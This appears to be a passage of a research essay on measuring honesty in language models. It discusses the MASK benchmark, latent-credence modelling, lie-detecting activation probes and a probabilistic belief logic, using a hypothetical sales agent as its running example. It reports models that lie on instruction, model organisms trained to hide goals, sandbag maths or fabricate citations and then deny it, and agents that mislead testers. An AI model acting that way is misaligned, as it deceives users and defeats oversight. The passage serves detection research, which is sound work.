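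One of the benchmark's best-known findings is that larger models are more accurate but less honest. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. The negative correlation weakened but did not disappear when Ren and colleagues left out the cases where a model had no belief, so smaller models had seemed more honest partly because they more often had no belief to contradict.

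On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses 500 unpublished cases, later models have honesty scores from about 42% to 96%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 72%, and 82% when it reasons before answering. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives about 45% for the model it covers and 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 has a lower honesty rate than the other Claude models released since Mythos Preview, so newer models are not always more honest. Mythos 5.1 will write that the moon landing was faked if instructed to in the system prompt. In its reasoning, the model notes that the claim is false but goes along with it, partly because it considers the response "low-harm". Reasoning like this helps a tester because it provides evidence of disbelief from the same run as the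 false statement, whereas the neutral answer comes from a different run.

A MASK score probably doesn't predict much about agents. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the scores of 12 vision-language models with how often each won as the impostor in a social-deduction game, and found no statistically significant relationship. Twelve models are too few to rule out a relationship, and winning such a game takes skill as well as willingness to deceive. Still, MASK mostly measures single answers to single prompts, so it may not capture how the Seller behaves in a negotiation.

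### One credence behind sixteen answers

A yes-or-no answer under neutral conditions doesn't show how confident the model is, and it may depend on the wording of the question. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat each answer as a noisy reading of a hidden credence z, the model's degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that some event is true in a given case. If the model behaves as though it has beliefs, z alone should be enough to predict its answers to quite different questions about that case.

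They tested nine models in three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in a game of Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average outcome. Each domain had 500 cases, and for each case the model answered 16 prompts:

- three requests for an assessment: a numerical probability, a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice among five probability ranges
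- one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient
- four decisions with a stated threshold, such as "screen if the probability is at least 20%"
- four bets, such as one that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise
- four decisions with stated costs, such as a missed case costing four times as much as a needless test

Someone who maximises the expected payoff would choose the same action in each of the last three groups (the 20% threshold, the 4-to-1 bet and the fourfold cost), so any difference in the model's answers among these groups comes from the framing or from chance.

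For a yes/no decision j, where a_j = 1 means yes, the probability of a yes depends on z in this way:

logit Pr(a_j = 1 | z) = α_j + β_j · logit(z), with β_j > 0

Here logit(z) is the logarithm of the odds z/(1 − z). Because β_j is positive, a yes becomes more likely as z rises. A larger β_j makes the switch from no to yes sharper. The switch is centered at logit(z) = −α_j/β_j, where both answers are equally likely. Smolin and Wilder model the numerical probability with a Beta distribution with mean z, which ties this hidden number to the ordinary probability scale.

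Without these restrictions, a good fit would show nothing, because a single real number can encode any behaviour if the rule for decoding it is complicated enough. The method also assumes that the 16 answers are independent given z, so z must account for any dependence among them.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the parameters on one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three assessments to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions to predict the assessments. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the prediction ranks in the right order (0.5 is chance), and by R², the share of the variation in the answers that the prediction explains. For highly capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95 and R² about 60 to 90%. Less capable models scored much lower. Their choices still rose with z, but weakly and noisily.

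Two further results support the finding. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate on kinds of prompts and domains not used in the fitting, with an R² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Adding a second hidden number or using more flexible curves did not noticeably improve the predictions, so one credence per case seems to be enough for tasks like these.

For the best models, the numerical probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. A tester can therefore often just ask a strong model for a number, though this is a bad idea with a weak one.

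### A credence for the Seller's batch

Let z be the Seller's credence that the batch meets the limit. The tester gives the model the report and the contract, tells it that nothing will go to the Buyer, and asks four questions:

1. Should we release the batch if the rule is to release when the probability that it meets the limit is at least 33.3%?
2. Would you take a bet that gains 4 points if the batch meets the limit and loses 1 point if it doesn't? (This is worth taking above 20%.)
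3. Should we release the batch if holding back a good batch costs nine times as much as releasing a bad one? (Release is worthwhile above 10%.)
4. Should we release it if the threshold is 5%?

The Seller answers no, no, no and yes.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that z can only be 0.02, 0.10, 0.50 or 0.90, and that all four values were equally likely beforehand. Suppose also that earlier tests on many other batches gave β = 2 and showed that the model switches at the stated thresholds. The probability of a yes then simplifies to o²/(o² + t²), where o is the odds of z and t is the odds of the threshold. For z = 0.10 and the 20% threshold, o is 1/9 and t is 1/4, so the probability of a yes is 0.165 and the probability of a no is 0.835.

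| z | No at 33.3% | No at 20% | No at 10% | Yes at 5% | All four answers | Probability of this z afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.967 | 0.131 | 0.125 | 28% |
| 0.10 | 0.953 | 0.835 | 0.500 | 0.817 | 0.325 | 72% |
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.997 | 0.0001 | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | 1.000 | under 0.0001 | under 0.1% |

Multiplying across each row gives the probability of all four answers, and dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the last column. The average of z, weighted by the last column, is about 0.08. So if the tester now asks the Seller to state a probability, the answer should be near 8%. An answer of 60% would mean that the model of the Seller's behaviour is wrong or that its answers don't all come from one belief.

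If the Seller's first answer were yes instead, it would release the batch at the 33.3% threshold but decline the more generous offers at 20% and 10%. The best candidate for z would still be 0.10, but the four answers together would be 20 times less probable under it (0.016 instead of 0.325). A tester can always calculate a z, but whether it counts as a belief depends on how well it predicts other answers.

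The logic also needs a yes or no for B, so the tester has to choose cut-offs. If disbelief means a credence below 0.10, a Seller with z = 0.08 believes that the batch fails, and sentence 1 can be a lie. If the cut-off is 0.05, the same Seller has no belief either way, and sentence 1 is bullshit. The data don't determine the cut-off, so the tester has to state one in the specification before the test.

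### Whether prediction is enough for belief

In the version of interpretationism by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman that Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. On this view, a tester who finds such a hypothesis has not missed a further fact about the system's beliefs hidden in its weights. People give answers that depend on framing and violate the laws of probability, and we still say they have beliefs, so the contradictions in a language model's answers don't by themselves show that it has none.

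Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. The sceptic's argument is reasonable, since a hospital risk calculator with 16 fixed rules would pass the test almost perfectly, and few people would say that it believes the patient is ill. An interpretationist can reply that the calculator does only one thing, whereas the same language model handles patients, werewolves and survey experiments. But all of those tasks were one-off decisions about a yes/no question. Human beliefs also change with new evidence and guide long plans, and the study provides little evidence about long plans.

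We can check the Seller for honesty without settling whether it really has beliefs. If the model would refuse to bet on the batch, refuse to release it and put the batch's chances at 8%, its message to the Buyer conflicts with how it acts when the facts matter. That is a legitimate complaint whether or not "belief" is the right word for the pattern. However, this brings an interpretationist's mentalistic definition quite close to a behavioural one, since "belief" becomes a short name for what the model would do across many situations.

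The interpretationist account is hard to apply to an agent in use because it assigns beliefs and desires together, and many different pairs can explain the same action. Smolin and Wilder's prompts mostly avoid this problem by giving the model the payoffs. The Seller's message to the Buyer comes with no stated payoffs. It might come from a belief that the batch passes or from a goal of closing the sale, so the belief cannot be inferred from the message alone.

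### Which Seller holds the belief

So far "the Seller" has been the name of one believer, but the belief could belong to the model (one set of weights), a running instance (those weights together with the text now in the context window), or a persona (the character that a system prompt sets up).

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a model's belief depends on the instance as well as the weights. They used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, and 30 cases per domain. For each case they sampled five separate passages of reasoning, for example about how likely a certain player was to be a werewolf. They then sampled five numerical probabilities from the end of each passage, which gave 750 answers per model and domain. The passage an answer came from typically explained about half of the variation among answers on the same case, though it shouldn't have mattered if the weights alone fixed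 the belief.

In a second test they inferred z from some answers and used it to predict others, either from the same passage or from a different passage on the same case. Answers from a different passage usually still had some predictive power, so instances of one model tend to believe similar things. Answers from the same passage generally predicted better, sometimes by a lot.

For the Seller, this is a reason to put the questions to a copy of the instance that wrote the message, with the same report and the same reasoning up to that point. The weights alone encode no belief about this batch, although they do encode the arithmetic. But a closer copy also keeps more of the original's incentive, because the instruction to sell is in the context too. Removing that instruction and keeping the report is probably the best compromise, and the tester can check whether the answer changes when the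 reasoning is removed.

Personas are a harder problem, and branching does not test them. In MASK, the model speaks under pressure in whatever role the scenario assigns, but answers the neutral questions as "a helpful assistant". If beliefs belong to personas, the benchmark compares one persona's statements with another persona's beliefs. A mismatch then need not be a lie, just as an actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" on stage isn't lying, even though he would deny it offstage.

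At least one developer has changed the grading for this reason. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses MASK-Rectified, which doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously role-playing and aware of it. On this version, the dishonesty rate was 0.67% for Grok 4.5 and 1.90% for Grok 4.6. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) had earlier reported 27% for Grok 4.20 and 43% for Grok 4 on a different modified version of MASK. Some of the drop may be real improvement, since the models differ, but the definition of role-play could also make a big difference to the score.

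The exemption makes sense for fiction, where the audience knows the speaker is playing a role, but it would be a bad rule for the Seller. Its operator may well have told it to play an enthusiastic sales representative, and the model may know it is playing a role, but the Buyer sees only a claim about a batch of units. A checker who wants to exempt role-play should require that the hearer, not just the model, could recognise it.

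### When the answers are a poor guide

Rewording a question can change the answer. Smolin and Wilder found that the weaker models switched from no to yes at different credences depending on the framing, and often needed a higher credence to accept a bet than to take the equivalent decision. These effects were largely absent in the strongest model. Where they do occur, a single belief can still explain the answers. Suppose a model puts an event at 60% but turns down a bet on it at 2-to-1 odds. If its willingness to bet still rises steadily with its credence, it may just have a stricter cut-off for bets, as a person who dislikes risk does. The fitted α for bets accounts for this difference, but a tester who relies on one question can't make that correction. MASK asks the identical question three times, which catches random variation but not an effect of the wording. Only its two related questions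 offer some protection against that.

A much worse problem is a model that also misleads when asked neutrally. Deleting the sales instruction removes an incentive that came from the prompt, but not one that came from training. Suppose training has rewarded the Seller so consistently for selling stock that it tells the tester, too, that the batch passes. Its answers to the neutral questions in MASK would then match its statement under pressure, and it would count as honest but inaccurate. The latent-variable method would also miss the deception, because a Seller that answered all 16 prompts as though z were 0.95 would be coherent and the fit would be excellent. Smolin and Wilder did not test models with a motive to mislead, so their high concordance figures are evidence that the models answered coherently, but not that they answered candidly.

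A tester can sometimes get around this by disguising the question. For example, the tester could give the same model the numbers as an anonymous exercise, with 12 faulty items among 400 and a limit of 2%. If the model gets the exercise right but its own batch wrong, poor arithmetic is no longer a good explanation. This works only if the model doesn't connect the exercise with the sale, and it doesn't work for beliefs that can't be separated from their subject. These limits are one of the main reasons to look inside the model as well.

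Finally, a model may have no stable belief to estimate. Ren and colleagues found that larger models passed their consistency checks more often, but Scale Labs reports that between about 25% and 35% of responses are still evasive or come from a model without a belief. MASK's scoring rule is too generous to such responses. Suppose the Seller gives inconsistent answers about how long the units will last, and then assures the Buyer that they will last ten years. MASK would not count this as a lie, so the assurance would raise the honesty score. BIC logic would classify it as bullshit, meaning a statement that the speaker believes to be neither true nor false.

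Even that name may be premature, because "no belief" covers different situations. If a Seller's answers about lifetimes all point to a credence near 0.5, it has a stable view that the claim could go either way, and sentence 3 is bullshit in the technical sense. Another Seller might say 10% in one run and 90% in the next. If its answers become consistent once the tester fixes the reasoning before the question, the Seller has a separate belief in each run, and sentence 3 could be a lie in one run and sincere in another. If the answers still vary widely, the tester has no value for B and should leave the entry blank.

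## Reading belief from a model's internal activations

A Seller that misleads the tester as well as the Buyer may pass any test that relies on its answers. A tester who has the model's weights can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the activations encode that the batch fails, the tester might detect this even when the Seller writes "The batch meets the limit." Most attempts to read activations this way use probes.

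### How a probe works

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The model's layers transform these vectors in turn, passing information from earlier tokens to later ones. The vector at the last token of "The batch meets the limit" can therefore carry information about the whole sentence and the test report before it.

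To train a probe, researchers collect labelled statements, run each one through the model, and save the vector from a chosen layer and token. The probe receives only this vector, h, and never the text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score

s = w · h + b

and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b so that the output is close to 1 for one label, say "falsehood", and close to 0 for the other. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but suppose there were only two, 1.2 and 0.4, and training had settled on w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. Then s = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the output is 0.82. The tester picks a threshold and flags every statement that scores above it.

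The 0.82 is the probe's estimate, not the model's own credence. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, compare a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answer. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but they aren't what the uncle believes. Similarly, training rewards a probe for matching the labels, using whatever information in the activation vector helps.

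### Probes that found something other than truth

In an early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When its Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes on true and false statements about subjects such as cities and chemical elements. Each probe did fairly well when tested on a subject it had not been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the method on a larger model and got 81 to 83% accuracy on scientific facts. When they negated the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to about 37 to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to 53 to 60%.

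Burns and colleagues had proposed a method in 2022 that needs no labels, called contrast-consistent search. It uses pairs made up of a statement and its negation. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two, training minimises the average of

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term pushes the two outputs to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second stops the probe from giving 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues reported accuracy that was often above 80%. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple sentences, the probes' loss was close to zero, but their accuracy was 50 to 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. Most had only learned which sentences contained a negation. A probe that outputs 0.99 for every sentence without "not" and 0.01 for every sentence with it has a loss of 0.0001, regardless of which sentences are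 true.

More varied data might fix these particular failures, but Levinstein and Herrmann also object more generally that researchers can only label sentences whose truth is settled, and among such sentences "true" coincides with other properties, such as "true and commonly believed". Coherence doesn't separate these properties either, because the probabilities that a sentence is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to 1. A probe that detected common belief rather than truth would be useless for the Seller, since there is no common belief about this batch.

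### Four conditions for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions that something inside a model should meet before we call it a belief. Each condition is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: where we expect the model to know the answer, the beliefs we decode should mostly be true. Otherwise they can't help explain why the model performs so well.
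- Coherence: the results should be consistent across negations, combinations and rewordings. "The batch meets the limit" and "the batch is within the limit" should get the same value.
- Uniformity: the same decoding method should work across subjects, so a probe trained on capital cities should also work on batches of units.
- Use: the model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. Suppose researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model then recommends taking a newspaper out in the rain, it was probably using that representation.

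No single condition is enough to show that a probe reads belief. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate on their own data but incoherent under negation. The rebuilt contrast-consistent probes were inaccurate, though coherent in a narrow sense. Marks and Tegmark, whose work Herrmann and Levinstein discuss, found that the direction separating true from false could differ even between positive and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity.

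Whether a model uses a belief is the hardest condition to test because what the model does with the belief depends on its goals. A model that aims to mislead needs accurate beliefs as much as an honest one does. Researchers can test for use by altering the activations and seeing whether the model's answers get worse, but a high classification score alone doesn't show that the model uses the information.

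### Labels that presuppose belief

To train or test a probe for lying, researchers must first decide which example statements are lies. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a common rule, which counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise answers correctly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such labels presuppose claims about what the model believes, which are what is in doubt.

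A model may make a false statement only as a conditioned response. If researchers fine-tune it to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, it may learn just that reaction, without believing that the answers are false. It might even learn that the name changes which answer is right.

A prompt can also change what the model believes rather than give it a reason to lie. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. So Gemini may be sincere when it says "I am Qwen", even though it would say otherwise in other contexts.

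Role-play can also look like lying. One prompt from the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and gaze, as though it were writing a scene. In another test, the prompt said that the right answer to a virology question would help the user build a bioweapon, and asked for a single letter. Gemma 3, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter, then explained that this was deliberate. An automatic labeling system would mark this as a lie, but a model trying to fool the user would be unlikely to add that explanation.

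Researchers who look for knowing falsehoods instead of strategic deception don't have to establish intent. Smith and colleagues point out that the other difficulties remain, since whether a falsehood is "knowing" still depends on what the model believes. Training a belief into a model doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers then have to check that the model holds it.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have some fault. They found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. They then trained 13 new ones, using only examples in which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief. Some of these models assume that the user is a woman but deny having any view of the user's gender when asked. If the user asks one of them to translate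 "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine ending. In 78% of new situations like this, the versions built on the later of two base models acted on the gender they had been trained to assume.

Probes did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest statements passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for an existing probe and from 0.81 to 0.65 for a new one, where chance is 0.5. Cooney and colleagues also acknowledge that their approach is partly circular. Showing that a model holds a belief it denies already means detecting the lie, so their tests can only contain lies that someone could detect in some setting.

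### Three grounds for attributing a belief

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues avoid defining belief in general. They count a model as believing a statement s in a context C if any one of three conditions holds:

1. C contains clear evidence for s, such as a tool result that states it.
2. C contains a pressure that should, given the model's training, lead it to say ¬s, but the model says s with high probability after the smallest change that removes the pressure. The changed context must not contain a competing incentive.
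3. The model performs well on training data that it could not have learned to predict without internalising s.

The Seller meets condition 1 for "12 of 400 units failed" because that figure is in the report. The report doesn't include the conclusion that the batch fails, so the tester still needs the neutral question for that belief. Probably none of the conditions holds for "These units will last ten years" or for its negation. If so, the sentence is not a knowing falsehood, and the probe should not flag it. A probe with only two classes, knowing falsehoods and everything else, cannot distinguish bullshit from a sincere statement.

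Under condition 1, anyone can label a transcript by reading it, and the label is the same for every competent model. The researchers used these labels to build a dataset of 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a knowing falsehood. They made about three quarters of the transcripts by adding a question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an answer to existing conversations. The original reply and the added answer can each be honest or deceptive, in any combination, so knowing that the original reply was false isn't enough to get the label right.

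They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, based on a comparison with Claude Fable 5's labels. A more serious limitation is that most of the models they probed had written none of the text, so the probes learned mostly from models processing falsehoods that the transcript attributes to them rather than producing their own.

### The same denial from two models

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer customers towards renting computing power from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and to deny having this goal. A model without the goal can give the same denial honestly, so they tested whether a probe could distinguish the lies from the honest denials. They removed both models' reasoning, which would have revealed which denials were lies, and applied their most complex probe, a small neural network with about 7.6 million parameters. It detected 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged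 3% of the honest denials. A randomly chosen lie scored higher than a randomly chosen honest denial 99.5% of the time.

Nobody could do this from the text, so the activations must have carried information missing from the text. But two models can differ in ways that have nothing to do with lying. A second test therefore compared a single model's denials of its own hidden goal, which are lies, with its denials of goals it doesn't have. The researchers ran this test on the Bird Labs model and seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained. After each denial they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for the answer "No" from its score for "Yes". This cancels any tendency of the probe to give a particular conversation a high score.

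They also tried a much simpler method, called self-report, which uses only the model's probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes" to the same question, without a probe. The last two columns give the share of lies each method caught when the threshold allowed at most 2% false alarms.

| What the model hides | How often a lie outscores an honest denial (probe) | Lies caught by the probe | Lies caught by self-report |
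|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 99.7% | 94% | 89% |
| Deflects requests that could harm animals | 94% | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters apparent Anthropic researchers | 91% | 42% | 7% |
| Fabricates citations | 91% | 37% | 28% |
| Favours itself when comparing assistants | 90% | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 83% | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 81% | 48% | 74% |
| Fails maths questions in English on purpose | 63% | 5% | 6% |

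Bird Labs is by far the easiest case for the probe. Across all eight models, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and self-report caught 39%. For denials of this kind, a tester who can read the model's output probabilities should therefore try self-report before training a probe. The two methods do well on different models, so using both may work even better.

The Bird Labs model has the goal only when a line in the system prompt marks the customer as "enterprise". In tests with questions about computing power, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 answers to enterprise customers and in none of 159 answers to "free" customers. It denied the goal to both groups. At the threshold used in the table, the probe flagged 2% of the denials to free customers. The researchers suggest that the persona that talks to free customers may believe it has no such goal. If so, a tester who probes a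 copy of the Seller under a different system prompt could find no sign of lying, even though the copy that talks to Buyers is lying.

The results for the model that fails maths questions are harder to interpret. When the researchers put an example of its own deliberate failure earlier in the conversation, the probe scored lies above honest denials 93% of the time, up from 63%. They take this as evidence that the model didn't necessarily believe it had the goal until it saw the example. That may be right, but the example also adds evidence of the behaviour to the text, which makes the test more like the transcripts the probe was trained on. A probe is also hard to prove wrong if researchers can respond to a missed lie by doubting that the model held the belief, so they need independent evidence for the belief.

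### Which difficulties remain

The 2026 design deals best with the objection that labels presuppose belief. When the evidence is in the context, the label depends on the transcript rather than on a guess about what a particular model believes. This still assumes that the model took in the evidence, which is reasonable for a strong model and a short report, but less so for one number in a long log. For the models with hidden goals, the researchers kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed the goal. This makes it less likely that the lies they kept were mere reflexes, but it excludes any lie that leaves no trace in the reasoning.

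The design partly addresses the problem that context shifts belief. Its definition ties belief to a context, so the Seller can believe one thing with the sales prompt and another without it. But condition 2 uses an answer given without pressure as evidence of belief under pressure, and Smith and colleagues' Qwen example shows how that inference can fail.

In one experiment, researchers chose exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then told it that the answer key gave a different answer. A model that switches to the key's answer might be giving in, or it might sincerely trust the key. So the researchers also asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the key, and tested the probe on its reply. "Yes" is false in either case, provided the model knows what it would have answered. On all but the smallest models, the probe caught between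 53% and 97% of these lies, with a false-alarm rate of at most 7%.

Role-play remains a problem because a probe trained on the dataset may well flag a character's lie even when the user knows the model is playing a part. The definition covers only asserted statements, which could exclude lines in a story, but the dataset includes deception games and conversations built from MASK.

The design does not cover half-truths, such as the Seller's "388 of 400 units passed". But Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open-source models and found that some reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

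### How often a flag is right

Catching 94% of lies with 3% false alarms doesn't mean that a flagged message is 94% likely to be a lie. That also depends on how common lies are. Suppose a tester checks 10,000 messages, of which 100 are lies:

- 94% of the 100 lies gives 94 correct flags.
- 3% of the 9,900 honest messages gives 297 false alarms.
- Of the 391 flags, 94 are right, or about 24%.

In general, if r is the share of lies caught, f the false-alarm rate and q the share of messages that are lies, the share of flags that are right is

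rq / (rq + f(1 − q))

If only one message in a thousand is a lie, the share of flags that are right falls to about 3%. If half of the messages are lies, it rises to 97%, so a probe can look very good in an experiment with similar numbers of lies and honest statements. If 1% of messages are lies, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 1% for half of the flags to be right. At the median result for the eight models, 40% of lies caught with 2% false alarms, about 17% of the flags would be right.

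The calculation also assumes that the false-alarm rate stays at 3% on new kinds of message. In the exam-question test, Hollinsworth and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate, but on two small models their more complex probes flagged between 20% and 97% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a calibration error in the published code for an earlier probe. Correcting it cut the share of lies caught from at least 96% to 73%. A tester should therefore measure the false-alarm rate on honest messages from the Seller's own kind of work.

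In this example, the absence of a flag is more informative than a flag. Only 6 of the 9,609 unflagged messages are lies, or about 0.06%. A flag raises the chance of a lie from 1% to 24%, which is too low for an accusation but high enough to justify asking the Seller neutral questions about that batch. Suppose those questions expose 90% of the lies and wrongly cast doubt on 5% of the honest messages. If the two checks make mistakes independently, about 85 lies and 15 honest messages would fail both. However, a Seller that has also learned to mislead the tester would pass the questions, leaving the tester with only the flag.

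## Checking which laws of the logic still hold

If a tester uses a cut-off to turn a measured credence into a yes-or-no belief, they have to check which theorems of BIC logic still hold.

Philosophers call the usual conversion the Lockean thesis, and Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, apply a version of it to language models. An agent believes a statement when its credence reaches a threshold t. If P(σ) is the Seller's credence in σ, then

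B_a σ holds exactly when P(σ) ≥ t, with t > 0.5

The Seller disbelieves σ when P(¬σ) ≥ t, which is the same as P(σ) ≤ 1 − t. If P(σ) is strictly between 1 − t and t, the Seller has no belief about σ. The examples below use t = 0.8, so a Seller that gives the batch an 8% chance of meeting the limit believes that it fails.

Sakama and colleagues prove their theorems only for yes-or-no belief. The threshold versions below are newly derived from the standard laws of probability and assume that the model's credences obey those laws. Real models' credences often don't, so each result also needs to be checked against the measurements.

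### No statement gets two labels

The Seller can't believe both σ and ¬σ, because its two credences would then add up to at least 2t, which is more than 1, and P(σ) + P(¬σ) = 1. The division into sincere statements, lies and intentional bullshit therefore still holds. If t were exactly 0.5, a Seller with a credence of 0.5 in each would count as believing both.

Models' stated probabilities of success and failure don't always add up to 100%. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models how likely various plans were to succeed and, separately, how likely they were to fail. The average total ranged from 92.3% to 116.6% across models. At t = 0.8, a model would need a total of at least 160% to believe both that a plan will succeed and that it will fail. Even for the model with the highest average total, 160% is more than three and a half standard deviations above that average,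 so the law against believing both seems to hold at this threshold. At t = 0.55, a total of 110% could be enough to break it.

The mismatch can still change a label. Suppose a model gives a probability of 18% when asked whether the batch passes and 74% when asked whether it fails. The first answer implies an 82% chance of failure, which makes "The batch meets the limit" a lie, while the second answer makes the same sentence bullshit. A tester should ask both questions and leave the label open if the answers conflict.

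### One lie still spoils a conjunction

In BIC logic, two lies joined by "and" make a lie, and so does a lie joined to an intentional sincere statement. The belief part of both theorems survives because a conjunction is never more probable than its parts:

P(λ ∧ σ) ≤ P(λ) ≤ 1 − t

A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. So if the Seller gives "the batch meets the limit" a credence of 0.08, it disbelieves "the batch meets the limit and ships on Tuesday", however sure it is about Tuesday. For the same reason, the conjunction of a sincere statement and a bullshit one is never sincere.

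The Seller's intention does not carry over from separate statements to their conjunction. If the Buyer's belief also depends on a threshold, a Seller can intend the Buyer to be 85% sure of each statement without intending it to be 80% sure of both together. A checker can infer that the Seller disbelieves the conjunction if it disbelieves one of the statements, but has to check separately whether the Seller intends the Buyer to believe the conjunction.

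Most models follow the conjunction rule most of the time. Cho and Koshiyama tested five models on 50 items and found that they broke the rule in 0 to 10% of cases. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared the probability that each of seven models gave directly for a claim with the probability implied by its answers about the claim's components. On one set of conjunctions, Claude Haiku 5.5's direct answers were too high by an average of 0.22 in log-odds. That would raise a credence of 20% to about 24%, which is enough to reclassify a borderline lie as bullshit but not a clear one. Gemini 3.8 Flash's direct answers tended to be too low, so not all language models overrate conjunctions.

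Credences also make some statements lies that wouldn't be lies under yes-or-no belief. In BIC logic, the conjunction of two bullshit claims is a lie only if the speaker believes that they can't both be true. With a threshold, the conjunction can be a lie even if the claims are unrelated. Suppose the Seller gives a 40% chance to the units lasting ten years and, independently, a 40% chance to copper getting cheaper this year. Either claim alone is bullshit. The chance that both are true is 16%, which is low enough to count as disbelief, so a Seller that asserts the conjunction is lying.

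### Sincerity does not add up

In BIC logic, the conjunction of two sincere statements is also sincere, but with a credence threshold it may not be. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the Seller is 85% sure that the testing machine was calibrated and 85% sure that the packaging is waterproof. Each claim is sincere on its own. If the two are independent, the Seller's credence in the conjunction is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, and the credence in its negation is about 0.28. Neither reaches 0.8, so the conjunction is classified as bullshit.

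Independence isn't essential to the failure. In general

P(λ ∧ σ) ≥ P(λ) + P(σ) − 1

so the conjunction in this example can have any credence from 0.70 to 0.85, depending on how the claims are related. To guarantee that two sincere statements make a sincere conjunction at t = 0.8, the Seller would have to be at least 90% sure of each. For n statements the requirement is 1 − (1 − t)/n, which is 98% for ten.

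A long message can count as a knowing falsehood even when every sentence in it is sincere. If the Seller holds ten independent claims at 0.85 each, their conjunction has a probability of just under 0.20, so the Seller disbelieves it. Philosophers call this the preface paradox, after the author who stands by each claim in a book but admits in the preface that it must contain mistakes. Nobody would call that author a liar, so a checker should apply the test to a conjunction only when the speaker vouches for the whole conjunction, for instance by writing "everything in this report is correct".

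Two other proofs use the same step, so they fail too. Withholding two facts no longer amounts to withholding their conjunction, because the Seller may believe each fact without believing the conjunction. Two half-truths aimed at the same false conclusion no longer necessarily form a half-truth when joined with "or", because the proof combines two of the Seller's beliefs about how the Buyer reasons.

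### Consistency and closure

Beliefs that are each reasonable can conflict, as in the Seller's batch of 400 units. Suppose the report gives the total of 12 failures but doesn't identify the units. Each unit then has a 388 in 400, or 97%, chance of having passed. The Seller therefore believes of each unit that it passed, and also believes that 12 of them failed. These 401 beliefs cannot all be true. BIC logic excludes such an agent, since axiom K would combine the beliefs into a contradiction and axiom D rules out believing one. Yet this Seller has made no mistake. It is sincere if it says "unit 217 passed" but lying if it says "all 400 passed".

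A small enough set of beliefs is always consistent. Each believed statement has at most a 1 − t probability of being false, so the probability that k of them are all true is at least 1 − k(1 − t). At t = 0.8, this bound is positive for up to four statements, but five can conflict. For example, if one of five equally likely suppliers made the faulty part, the Seller believes of each supplier that it didn't make the part, and these five beliefs can't all be true.

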